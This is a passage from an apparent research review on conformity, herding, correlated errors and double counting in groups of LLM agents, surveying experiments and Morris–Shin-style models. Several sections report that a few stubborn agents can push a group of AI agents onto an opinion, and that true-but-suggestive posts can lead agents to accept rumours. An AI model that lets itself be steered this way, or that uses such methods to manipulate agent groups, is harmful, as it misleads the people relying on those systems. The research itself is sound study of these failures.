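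The order of the list may skew the strong-influence comparison in the opposite direction. When titles appeared in random order, people strongly preferred those near the top, whereas most models picked almost evenly from the whole list. Some of the human herding under strong influence may therefore have come from people picking whatever was at the top, in which case the experiment understates the gap between people and AI agents. According to the study, this holds only if showing the counts didn't make the models favour the top of the list too. Putting the least popular songs first would test this.

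The limit of four picks also matters. An agent choosing from titles alone has little private evidence, and a song that nobody picks can't win recommendations on its merits. When the researchers raised the limit to twelve, divergence and unpredictability fell, although the main patterns remained. So some of the effect comes from limiting how many songs agents can examine, which would amplify early leads even if each agent judged the lyrics independently.

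### Majority force

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) studied agents choosing between two arbitrary opinions, with no songs to judge and nothing else to favour either one. Each agent started with one of the opinions. The researchers then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the current opinions of all the others and asked it to choose again. The prompt didn't ask the agents to agree.

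Let m be the lead of the first option as a fraction of the group, so that m is 0 at an even split and 1 when everyone supports the first option. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed an S-shaped curve:

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

The number β is the majority force. At β = 0 an agent chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably it joins the majority. The equation makes the log-odds of choosing the first option equal to 2βm, and it also describes how atoms in a magnet line up with their neighbours.

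If 30 agents in a group of 50 support the first option and 20 the second, with β = 3, then m is 0.2, the log-odds are 1.2, and the next agent joins the majority 77% of the time. The majority leads by ten agents, so each of those ten adds 0.12 to the log-odds. Under Bayes' rule, an independent signal about some fact would add the same amount if it were right 53% of the time. A strong pull towards the majority can therefore come from a very small weight on each peer.

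Whether a group reaches agreement depends on two thresholds for β. Near an even split, tanh(βm) is approximately βm, so a small lead of m tends to become βm once everyone has chosen again. Chance leads therefore grow if β is above 1 and die out if it is below. Full agreement requires a higher β, because even once everyone agrees, each agent still defects with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents has fewer than one expected defector only if β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000.

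In 20 simulations with 50 agents each, groups running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always reached full agreement within ten rounds, and groups running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models the majority force weakened as the group grew, so each has a critical size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues put this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, the journal version published in *Science Advances* in August 2026, states that the critical size exceeds 1,000 agents for advanced models.

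In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) quotes De Marzo describing the design as "two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". Following the majority is a sensible way to settle such a question, as when friends choose between two equally good restaurants.

### Groups that settle against their own leaning

Models do have leanings on most real questions, and a majority can pull against them. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports a companion experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political, with a few trivial ones such as tea and coffee. The equation gains a second parameter:

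P(m) = ½ × {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The bias h measures how strongly the model leans towards the first opinion. It is the lead, as a fraction of the group, that the opposing opinion needs to cancel that leaning. At h = 0.2, an agent is undecided when the group is split 60–40 against the first opinion.

With a large enough β and a small enough h, a group can get stuck on the opinion that its members lean against. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. At an even split, each agent chooses the first opinion 69% of the time, and a group that starts evenly divided moves towards it. But if more than about 72% of the group start with the second opinion, the equation predicts that support for it will grow to about 94% and stay there for a very long time. This trap exists only when β is above 1 and

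|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the limit is 0.27.

Simulations with 50 agents followed this pattern. When groups running on Gemma 3 27B started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always moved towards the first. When 70% of agents started with the second, some groups ended with the first and others with the second. When 90% did, nearly all groups stayed with the second. Groups running on the same model always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels, however lopsided the start. More than 60% of the opinion pairs were inside the trap for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Groups that started with 95% support for the disfavoured opinion generally stayed there if the equation placed the pair inside the trap and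 recovered if it did not.

Outsiders can also push a group into the trap. The researchers added 35 stubborn agents, which never changed their opinion, to a group of 50 ordinary ones. The ordinary agents adopted that opinion and kept it after the researchers removed the stubborn ones. No agent had any memory, so the group's current opinions were the only trace of the stubborn agents' influence. The stubborn agents numbered 70% of the ordinary ones in this example, but the study reports that fewer than 10% were enough in some cases.

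"Misalignment" here means that a group reaches a different outcome than it does when it starts evenly split. AlphaGalileo's press release on the earlier study, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, describes groups in the follow-up as "collectively making the wrong decisions", but the experiment had no right or wrong answers. The prompt listed the opinions of 49 other agents but not the agent's own previous opinion, so the agent had only its model's general leaning to weigh against the list.

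### Group size and what each agent sees

Larger groups found it harder to agree in the majority-force experiment. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that group size can have quite different effects when agents meet in pairs. In their naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Their scores rise if the words match and fall if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and no agent sees the whole group.

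The researchers measured how likely each of four models was to say each word given every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly. Interaction led some groups to amplify a preference that single agents already had, and others to develop one where single agents had none. Other groups settled on the word that their members had initially disfavoured. For the pair "her" and "his", agents with almost identical starting tendencies converged on "her" if they ran on Qwen or Phi and on "his" if they ran on GPT-4o or Llama.

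Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word in every run. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Early luck largely decides the outcome in small groups, but it averages out in large ones, where the outcome depends on how the model responds to its memory. Adding agents weakened the pull towards agreement in the majority-force experiment but doesn't here, probably because an agent that can remember only five encounters sees no more in a group of 10,000 than in a group of ten. A large group of this kind can settle on the same word every time even though its members initially disfavoured it. For one pair of words, Llama groups did so only when they had six or more members.

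Most deployed agents will see a particular set of contacts, rather than the whole group or random partners. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated networks of 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post. In the prompt, they described the agent as a social media user trying to maximise engagement and told it how many of the accounts it followed supported the post. An agent that declined got another chance whenever more of its contacts shared the post.

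Whether an agent shared a post depended on how many contacts it had and on the post's content, as well as on the fraction of contacts who had shared it. When 2 out of 10 contacts had shared a post, an agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 out of 100 had, the rate was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Content mattered most when an agent had few contacts. If one of three contacts had shared, agents shared a post in favour of gun rights 82% of the time and each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. On a sparse network, the gun-rights post spread from 1.6% of the agents to 73%.

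Repeated requests made the agents' responses count for more. If f(m) is the probability that an agent shares when asked with m contacts already sharing, the probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

1 − [1 − f(1)] × [1 − f(2)] × … × [1 − f(m)]

An agent with a 20% chance of sharing each time it is asked has a 49% chance of sharing at least once in three requests. A system that keeps asking its agents to reconsider can therefore produce a large cascade even when they decline most requests.

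Baumann and Starnini could predict the cascades closely when they measured this response for every number of contacts that occurred in their networks. When they used one average response for all agents, they usually predicted that posts would spread too easily, and the errors grew the more the number of contacts varied between agents. The study used one small model, one prompt and four posts, so the percentages may not carry over. Its results still raise a problem for calculations, like the one for the legal task, that assume an agent gives each earlier choice the same weight however many it sees.

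### Conformity without a right answer

Bayes' rule is a benchmark for overweighting only when there is a right answer and the agent can judge how reliable each source is. None of the five group studies met those conditions.

| Study | Right answer | Private evidence | Reason to agree with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues (songs) | No | Persona, titles and four sets of lyrics | None given |
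| De Marzo and colleagues (arbitrary options) | No | None | None given |
| De Marzo and colleagues (opinion pairs) | No | None, only the model's leaning | None given |
| Flint and colleagues (naming game) | No | None, only the model's leaning | Points for matching |
| Baumann and Starnini (sharing posts) | No | None, only a response to the post | Instruction to maximise engagement |

In the naming game, the agents' only task is to agree, so an agent that ignored its partners would play badly. The sharing experiment leaves the benchmark undefined for a different reason, which is that the prompt doesn't specify whether contacts who haven't shared a post have seen and rejected it or haven't seen it. If they rejected it, 20 sharers out of 100 are stronger evidence against the post than 2 out of 10. If they haven't seen it, only the sharers count, and 20 of them are stronger evidence in its favour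 than 2.

The song experiment comes closest to a test of overweighting, because its independent worlds show what agents choose when they can't see each other's choices. But rational agents in a cascade would also show divergence, unpredictability and a lack of self-correction. The comparison with people is more informative, because groups whose members rely more on their own judgement should recover more often, and the human groups did recover. This shows only that the AI agents probably relied on others more than people did, not that they relied on others too much, since people may rely on others too little.

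Dolan describes a related experiment in which Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia gave models simple visual puzzles with right answers, such as which of two lines matched a third in length. Working alone, the models were right every time. When the prompt said that a group had chosen the other line, the models began to choose it too, and did so more often if the group was described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots". Because the models had strong private evidence, overweighting is a more plausible explanation here than it is for songs or arbitrary opinions. But the researchers scripted the group's answers, so the experiment measured how one agent responds to a wrong majority and didn't test how a group of agents would form one.

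## The case that shared evidence and copied models matter more

According to the second view, shared errors and the order in which agents speak are a greater danger to groups of AI agents than any bias in how the agents weigh each other's choices. Agents can share errors because they run on the same model or have read the same document. The basic cascade model leaves out these errors because its private signals are independent.

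### Copies that fail together

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured how much protection a group gets from having several copies of a model check the same thing. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on teammates' hints. In their version, each of the four players privately followed one of two conventions. Under the first, a hint about colour meant "play the newest of these cards" and a hint about number meant "keep these cards". The second swapped the two meanings.

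The models read transcripts of the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred each player's convention. Each player has three teammates who need to understand the convention, so the researchers used three separate answers from one model to represent them. The copies never saw each other's answers, so none could follow another.

The effective number of independent observers is the number of independent observers, each as accurate as one copy, that would all be wrong equally often:

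effective number = ln(probability that all three are wrong) / ln(probability that one is wrong)

If the copies' errors were independent, the probability that all three are wrong would be one copy's error rate cubed, and the formula would give 3. If the copies always failed together, that probability would equal one copy's error rate, and the formula would give 1. GPT-5.4-mini misread 32.4% of the players about whom the transcript contained evidence, and all three copies misread the same player 15.8% of the time. The effective number is therefore ln(0.158)/ln(0.324), or 1.64.

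| Three observers | One observer wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Copies of Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |
| Different Claude models | 17.4% | 7.5% | 0.5% | 1.48 |

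Opus 5.5 made about a third as many mistakes as GPT-5.4-mini, but all three of its copies failed together more than half as often as GPT-5.4-mini's did. This is because a model's errors can be spread evenly over many questions or concentrated on a few. Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time. The first has a 10% chance of error on every question, so three copies all fail on 0.1% of questions. The second always fails on one question in ten and never on the rest, so its copies all fail on 10% of questions. More accurate models seem to be closer to the second kind. When one Opus 5.5 answer misread a player, the other three answers for that game did too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini.

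Most of the joint failures occurred because some players were hard for any model to read. An estimate based only on the difficulty of each case and the model's accuracy fully explained how often copies of GPT-5.4-mini and Haiku 4.5 failed together, but copies of Opus 5.5 failed together 1.66 times as often as estimated. That excess comes from blind spots specific to the model, which a mixed team can avoid. A team of different Claude models all failed together less often than copies of Opus 5.5, even though the models were individually less accurate. Letting Opus 5.5 reason at maximum effort used 13 times as many tokens and left the effective number at 1.10.

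People also make correlated errors. In data that Beaumaster and Schrater reanalysed, three people labelling images were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. For judging emotions in video clips and for forecasting world events, the figure was 2.7 times. The errors of a group of AI agents may therefore be no more correlated than those of a group of people doing the same work, although changing the model supplier is a possible remedy only for the agents.

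Shared errors can help or hurt, depending on the task. Suppose two agents are each right 80% of the time. If a task fails only when both are wrong, it fails 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. If it fails when either agent is wrong, it fails 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. Copies are therefore a reasonable choice for a chain of steps that must all go right, but a poor one for checking each other's work.

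Mixing models also has limits. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are individually accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. Two of the best models may therefore make less independent errors than two mediocre ones.

Adding more copies does little to help. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that a prediction market of 1,000 agents running on the same model is worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A standard formula, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) cite in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, shows how this can happen. If k sources have normally distributed errors and every pair has correlation ρ, together they are worth

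k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent sources. With 1,000 sources, a correlation of about 0.71 gives 1.4. The value can never exceed 1/ρ however many sources there are, so another thousand agents would add almost nothing. Markets that mixed different models had much lower correlations.

Agents can also be more likely to follow each other when they are copies of the same model. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model adopts another source's wrong answer more readily if it already considered that answer plausible. A copy's mistake is likely to be an answer the model already considers plausible.

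### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect means counting reports that rest on the same evidence as if they were independent. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many people do this even when they know how the reports overlap. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, analysed a version of this error called naive inference, in which observers count every earlier choice as an independent signal.

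In the basic model, agents that report a probability instead of only a choice usually avoid cascades, but naive inference removes that protection. Suppose six agents report their log-odds in turn. A is the right answer, but the first two private signals favour B. Each signal for A adds one unit and each signal for B subtracts one, so a positive total favours A. A rational agent adds its own signal to the latest report, which already includes all the earlier signals. A naive agent adds its signal to the sum of all the earlier reports.

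| Agent | Own signal | Rational agent's report | Naive agent's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | +1 | 0 | −4 |
| 5 | +1 | +1 | −8 |
| 6 | +1 | +2 | −16 |

By the sixth report, the naive agents have counted the first signal 16 times and the second signal 8 times. Four of the six signals favoured A, so if each signal is right 70% of the time, the rational agent puts the probability of A at 84%. The naive agent puts it below one in 700,000.

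Agents can avoid double counting only if they know where the reports came from. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule based only on the content of reports can be right both when the reports are copies and when they are independent. For example, suppose two reports agree and each is right 70% of the time. The probability that they are right is still 70% if the second is a copy of the first, but 84% if they are independent. An agent that sees only the two matching reports has to give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least seven percentage points in one of them. An agent can therefore double count because it lacks information as well as because it reasons badly.

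Shao and colleagues tested the reasoning separately by telling models exactly how the evidence overlapped. In each of 2,976 cases, two independent sources issued three reports apiece about a yes-or-no question. Each report had a 65% chance of being right, but the correlation between reports from the same source varied. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports when the correlation is 0, but as only one when it is 1, because they are then copies. The prompt stated all the probabilities, so the researchers could compare the models' answers with the exact Bayesian ones.

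Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, were within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but two and one of the cases, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports from one source too much weight at every level of correlation:

| Correlation within a source | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight of three agreeing reports | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Haiku 5.5's estimated weight | 3.91 | 2.64 | 2.18 | 2.91 |

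Haiku 5.5 gave even independent reports 30% too much weight, which is ordinary overconfidence rather than double counting. But the error grew as the reports became more correlated, and copies got nearly three times the correct weight. If the two answers were equally likely at the start, receiving one 65% report three times would make such an agent about 86% confident instead of 65%. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave copies even more weight, at 3.4 and 5.5 times that of a single report. GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, gave reports too little weight. It often repeated the starting probability, and at the two middle levels of correlation it gave three agreeing reports less weight than one report deserves.

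The two models that got almost everything right were also the only ones run with reasoning turned on, so the experiment can't show whether they did better because they were more capable or because they had space to do the calculation. In a follow-up, the researchers withheld the correlation and described the overlap in words. Opus 5.5 matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases, and Sol in 435. This drop shows that the models' near-perfect performance depended on being given the correlation, which agents at work seldom have. It doesn't show that they double counted, because they could not have calculated the exact answer from a verbal description.

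*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* also reports mixed results. Most of the models it tested were sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources, but they also weighted messages by their claimed source, even when nothing in the conversation confirmed it.

A system that treats agreement among agents with the same evidence as corroboration can accept rumours that the evidence doesn't establish. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents feeds of true social media posts that suggested a rumour without establishing it. Five agents read each feed separately, and their majority vote still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. Another model, given the original feed and the five agents' reports, accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%.

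Most of the individual models accepted more than 65% of the rumours, so a majority vote was unlikely to correct their errors. If five agents had each independently accepted each rumour with 70% probability, a majority vote would have accepted 84% of the rumours. The actual votes stayed closer to the individual rates, as one would expect if some feeds misled nearly every agent and others misled few. The judge's results are more worrying, because the judge could check the agents' conclusions against the posts and still accepted most of the rumours.

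### Private facts that never reach the group

Agents with different evidence may still base their decision on the part they share. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts every member knows favour a wrong answer, while the facts that show the right one are split among the members. The members don't know in advance which facts the others lack.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) includes a task in which four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies and is reached by a bridge, and that East Town has shelter and volunteers and is reached by a tunnel. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent has one further fact that the others lack. The first knows that the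 river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a large fire is blocking the truck. North Hill is the right choice because it can still be reached by road, but no agent can work this out from its own facts. The private facts are of little use until the agents combine them, since a high river matters much more to an agent that also knows about the dam.

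Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, and tested 15 models on it. After discussion, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average. A single agent that had all the facts from the start was right 80.7% of the time. The best group result was 67.1%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Discussion didn't help GPT-5 Nano.

The agents could use the facts once they had them. In a test on 18 of the tasks, every agent had to disclose everything it knew in the first round. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1, and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So the agents had failed mostly because they agreed on an option before anyone had mentioned the decisive facts.

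Human groups have the same problem but did somewhat better on three tasks that both people and GPT-4.1 attempted. Discussion raised people's accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. It raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when the model had all the facts. Discussion therefore closed a little over half of the gap between initial and full-information accuracy for people, and less than a third of it for the model.

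Larger groups of GPT-4.1 agents generally did worse, with accuracy falling from 51.4% in groups of three to 2.3% in groups of seven. But the researchers used different tasks for different group sizes, and only about five for most sizes, so the tasks themselves may explain part of the decline. Most of the benchmark consists of automatically generated tasks, which were included only if GPT-4.1 agents nearly always got them wrong before discussion and nearly always got them right with all the facts. The 30.1% average is therefore not an estimate of how often groups fail in practice.

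Agents can fail a hidden-profile task even when they give each other's verdicts the right weight. Before the discussion, all four agents in the emergency task may favour East Town because they have read the same seven facts. Four votes for East Town then provide hardly more evidence than one, and an agent that discounted them correctly would still have only its own incomplete facts. Some of the failures probably also involve agents following each other, since the researchers describe weaker models agreeing with a proposal before the hidden facts came out. The experiment doesn't measure how much shared evidence and following each contributed to the failures.

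### Who speaks first

The order of arrival matters even in the basic cascade model, where the agents are rational. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that such structural features matter more to a group's safety than the quality of its individual models. "Interaction topology" here means who sees whose output, in what order, and how the system reaches a final decision.

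Their evidence comes from 5,760 invented loan applications covering every combination of a few details such as income, credit score and age. Four agents running on the same model played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. In the sequential version, each agent read the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one decided. The researchers changed only the order of speakers.

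With Llama 3.1 70B, the approval rate ranged from 71.5% to 93.2% across the 24 possible orders, and with Qwen 2.5 72B from 71.5% to 93.0% across the eight orders tested. With the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, it ranged from 36.4% to 95.4%. These figures come from the paper's appendix; its main text gives narrower ranges for the two Llama models. Approval was lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did.

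Agents running on the larger models agreed over 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of earlier errors. Agents running on the small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of earlier errors. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that the larger models' deliberation was largely an illusion, because the agents just passed the first decision down the chain.

The variation in approval rates across orders shows that the agents influenced each other. If every role had ignored the others, its approval rate would have been the same whatever its place in the chain. But the agents agreed almost perfectly within each order, while approval rates differed by more than 20 points between orders, so the same role must have judged many applications differently depending on what it had read. High agreement alone wouldn't prove influence, since four copies of a model that read the same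 application might agree without seeing each other's views.

But the experiment doesn't show that the agents gave others too much weight. All four had the same application and none had private evidence, so a cascade could suppress only their differing priorities. Deferring to a colleague's stated reasons may be sensible when an application is borderline. The claim that larger models are more prone to cascades also rests on a few models released in 2024.

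Removing the chain eliminated the order effect but created a different problem. The four agents judged applications separately, and a fifth agent combined their recommendations. With Llama 3.2 3B, this system approved 98.3% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores, so it barely distinguished good risks from bad. With Llama 3.1 70B, it approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high ones. Even when agents judge independently, a poor method of combining their answers can make the group's decisions poor.

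### Markets that read the same documents

The Financial Stability Board, in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the Bank of England, in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), warn that firms using the same models and data may take similar positions and then sell at the same time. Danielsson and Uthemann, in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), argue that AI could either steady or destabilise markets, but that its speed would probably make future crises more intense.

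Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, they can end up worse off even if it is better than every alternative each of them has, because their errors then coincide. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), which summarises this result, also describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which AI agents kept making similar choices even when the rewards favoured being different, while people in the same games learned to differ. In the paper's own simulated freight market, agents began with an extreme consensus about which carriers to use. Whether that consensus lasted depended on the market's rules, because prices, capacity and ratings responded to what the agents did.

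*Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* (Song) isolates the effect of agents reading the same documents. The agents traded cryptocurrencies in simulations based on minute-by-minute historical prices. They all saw the same market data, followed the same fixed risk limits, and couldn't communicate. Song varied only how many of their retrieved documents were the same.

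The average correlation between two agents' trades rose from 0.04 when their documents didn't overlap to 0.41 when they overlapped completely. The agents' combined positions became more volatile, but individual agents didn't systematically earn more. For 100 traders of equal size, swings in the total position would be almost three times as large at a correlation of 0.41 as at 0.04.

Song uses "herding" loosely here, since no agent saw another's trades. An agent that relied entirely on its own evidence would be just as exposed. The agents shared market data and risk limits, yet they traded almost independently unless their documents overlapped, which suggests that copied models are not always the main problem.

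### A test with independent evidence

The view that shared errors matter most and the view that agents follow others too much predict different results when agents have truly independent evidence. If shared evidence is the main cause of group failure, the agents should stop agreeing on wrong answers. If agents overweight others' choices, they should still herd more than Bayes' rule allows whenever they can see those choices.

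An experiment could draw a separate signal for each agent, tell the agents how reliable the signals are, and run the same group twice, once with earlier choices hidden and once with them visible. If agents agreed on wrong answers more often than the signals explain while choices were hidden, that would point to shared errors in the model. If this excess agreement appeared only when choices were visible, and was greater than a rational cascade would produce, it would point to overweighting of earlier choices. Repeating the experiment with a different model for each agent would show how much of the effect comes from using copies of the same model.

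Existing studies cover parts of this test. The Hanabi, rumour and trading experiments found correlated errors or actions among agents that couldn't see each other, so excessive deference can't explain the correlation. When Hashemi and colleagues let agents see earlier recommendations, every model moved away from its independent choices, a shift that shared songs and a shared model can't explain on their own. But the song task had no right answer, and the clinician, lawyer and analyst tasks, which supplied signals of known reliability, used scripted advisers rather than a group of agents.

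## What the right weight is and how to measure departures from it

The studies so far judge agents against different benchmarks, and the right weight for the same evidence depends on the benchmark. The clinician, lawyer and analyst tasks use Bayes' rule. Hashemi and colleagues compared AI agents with people and with agents that chose independently. The naming game rewards agents for matching each other.

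The differences are easiest to see when agents estimate a number. Suppose nine AI agents each estimate how many days a software migration will take. All nine see the same public signal, a forecast of 20 days. Each also has a private signal, its own analysis, and one agent's analysis gives 50 days. The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the variance of its error. In this section, A is the precision of the public signal, B is the precision of each private signal, and all errors are independent.

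### An agent that only wants to be right

With normally distributed errors and no other information, Bayes' rule tells the agent to average the two signals in proportion to their precision:

estimate = (A × public signal + B × private signal) / (A + B)

The public signal's share is A/(A + B). If the two signals are equally precise, that is one half, and the agent should report 35 days. (These shares add up to 1, unlike the decision weights used earlier, where Bayes' rule gives every signal a weight of 1.)

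When the public evidence consists of other agents' choices, the correct weight also depends on how much each choice reveals. *Steering the Herd* (2025) models agents whose signals differ in reliability. In its model, an agent's choice reveals its private signal exactly when the earlier public evidence puts the probability of an answer between 1 − q and q, where q is the reliability of the agent's signal. If the public evidence puts one answer at 84%, an agent with a 70% signal is in a cascade, so its choice should get a weight of zero. An agent with a 90% signal will still follow its signal, so its choice should get a weight of 1. An experimenter who expects a weight of 1 on every visible choice would mistake correct discounting for underweighting.

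### Agents that also gain from matching each other

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analysed a large population in which each agent wants its action to be close to the truth and also close to what the others do. They had investors and central bank announcements in mind. Everyone acts at the same time, so no cascade can form. The coordination motive r, a number between 0 and 1, is the importance of matching others relative to being right. The best action for an agent is

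action = (1 − r) × its estimate of the truth + r × its estimate of the average action

In equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour. To find it, suppose every agent gives its private signal a share k and the public signal a share 1 − k. Private signals are right on average, so an agent expects the average action to be k times its own estimate of the truth plus (1 − k) times the public signal. Putting this into the first equation gives

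action = (1 − r + rk) × its estimate of the truth + r(1 − k) × public signal

The private signal affects the action only through the estimate of the truth, where its share is B/(A + B). Its share in the action is therefore (1 − r + rk) × B/(A + B), which must equal k if the agent is to behave like everyone else. Solving for k gives B(1 − r)/[A + B(1 − r)], which leaves the public signal with

A / [A + B(1 − r)]

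With A = B and r = 0.5, the public signal's share is 2/3 instead of 1/2, and the agent in the example should report 30 days instead of 35.

The public signal gets extra weight because it is a better guide to what others will do. The agent with the 50-day analysis thinks the truth is about 35 days, so it expects the other agents' analyses to average 35. But the others have also seen the public forecast of 20, so it expects their estimates to average 27.5. It expects them to expect an average of 23.75. Each further step of reasoning about what others think moves the expected average halfway towards the forecast.

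No agent in this model makes a mistake, yet their estimates are less accurate than a Bayesian agent's. If each signal has an average squared error of 1, a Bayesian agent's estimate has an error of 0.50 and an equilibrium agent's has 0.56. Morris and Shin showed that a more precise public signal can even increase the error. Every agent gives it more weight, and the extra weight adds more error than the precision removes if the signal is still much noisier than the private ones.

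Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, objected that this happens only under unusual conditions. Greater public precision increases the error only if

A/B < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

The right-hand side is positive only when r is above one half, and it never exceeds 1/8. For the inequality to hold, the public signal's error variance must be more than eight times that of a private signal, which Svensson thought very unlikely for a central bank. He also showed that having the public signal is better than not having it whenever A is greater than B(2r − 1), which is always true if the signals are equally precise. In the migration example, the forecast reduces each agent's squared error from 1 to 0.56 even though the agents give it too much weight.

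Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) replied that they accepted these conclusions, but that the threshold is high when r is close to 1. At r = 0.95, a public signal does harm unless it is at least 90% as precise as a private one. They also gave an example in which the private signals share part of their error. The central bank can announce a figure with an independent error, or one that is twice as precise but contains some of the shared error. With r = 0.5, agents' squared error is 0.39 after the more precise announcement and 0.35 after the less precise one. Svensson answered that the more precise announcement is better if the bank's data contain no more of the shared error than the agents' signals do. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the original warning becomes considerably stronger when the central bank also acts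 on the economy directly.

Shared errors may be the most relevant case for AI agents. If the nine agents run on the same model that wrote the shared forecast, their private analyses will probably have the same blind spots as the forecast.

The equilibrium weight can also differ between agents that have equally good evidence. In *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, Murayama (2026) lets each agent care about matching only some of the others. In his example, Bob and Carol want to match each other, and Ann wants to match Bob. If matching makes up 90% of Bob's and Carol's goal and 30% of Ann's, and the signals are equally precise, his formula gives the public signal a weight of 91% for Bob and Carol and 64% for Ann. Public information can make Ann worse off because matching Bob means following his overreaction to it. In this example, that happens only if private signals are more than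 about four times as precise as the public one. Public information never does harm when all agents have the same total motive to coordinate.

If agents gain from acting differently from one another, as when they divide up places to search, the public signal should get less weight than Bayes' rule gives it. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, showed that in a broad class of games it should get more weight when agents gain from matching each other.

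A measured weight therefore can't show by itself whether an agent misjudged the evidence or wanted to agree. In the legal task, the ratio of private to public weight was about 0.52 (0.81/1.55). If Morris and Shin's formula carried over to a yes-or-no question, an agent that judged the evidence perfectly but had a coordination motive of about 0.48 would produce the same ratio. The prompts gave no reward for agreement, so the result still departs from what the task called for.

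### The weight that is best for the group

Morris and Shin also considered someone who cares only about the average of n agents' actions. The public signal's share should then be A/(A + nB). For nine agents and equally precise signals, that is one tenth. The errors in the nine private analyses mostly cancel out in the average, but an error in the shared forecast affects all nine estimates, so it doesn't cancel.

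This figure depends heavily on whether the private errors are independent. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible for copies of one model, nine analyses are only as informative as 1.8 independent ones. The best share for the forecast then rises from 10% to 36%.

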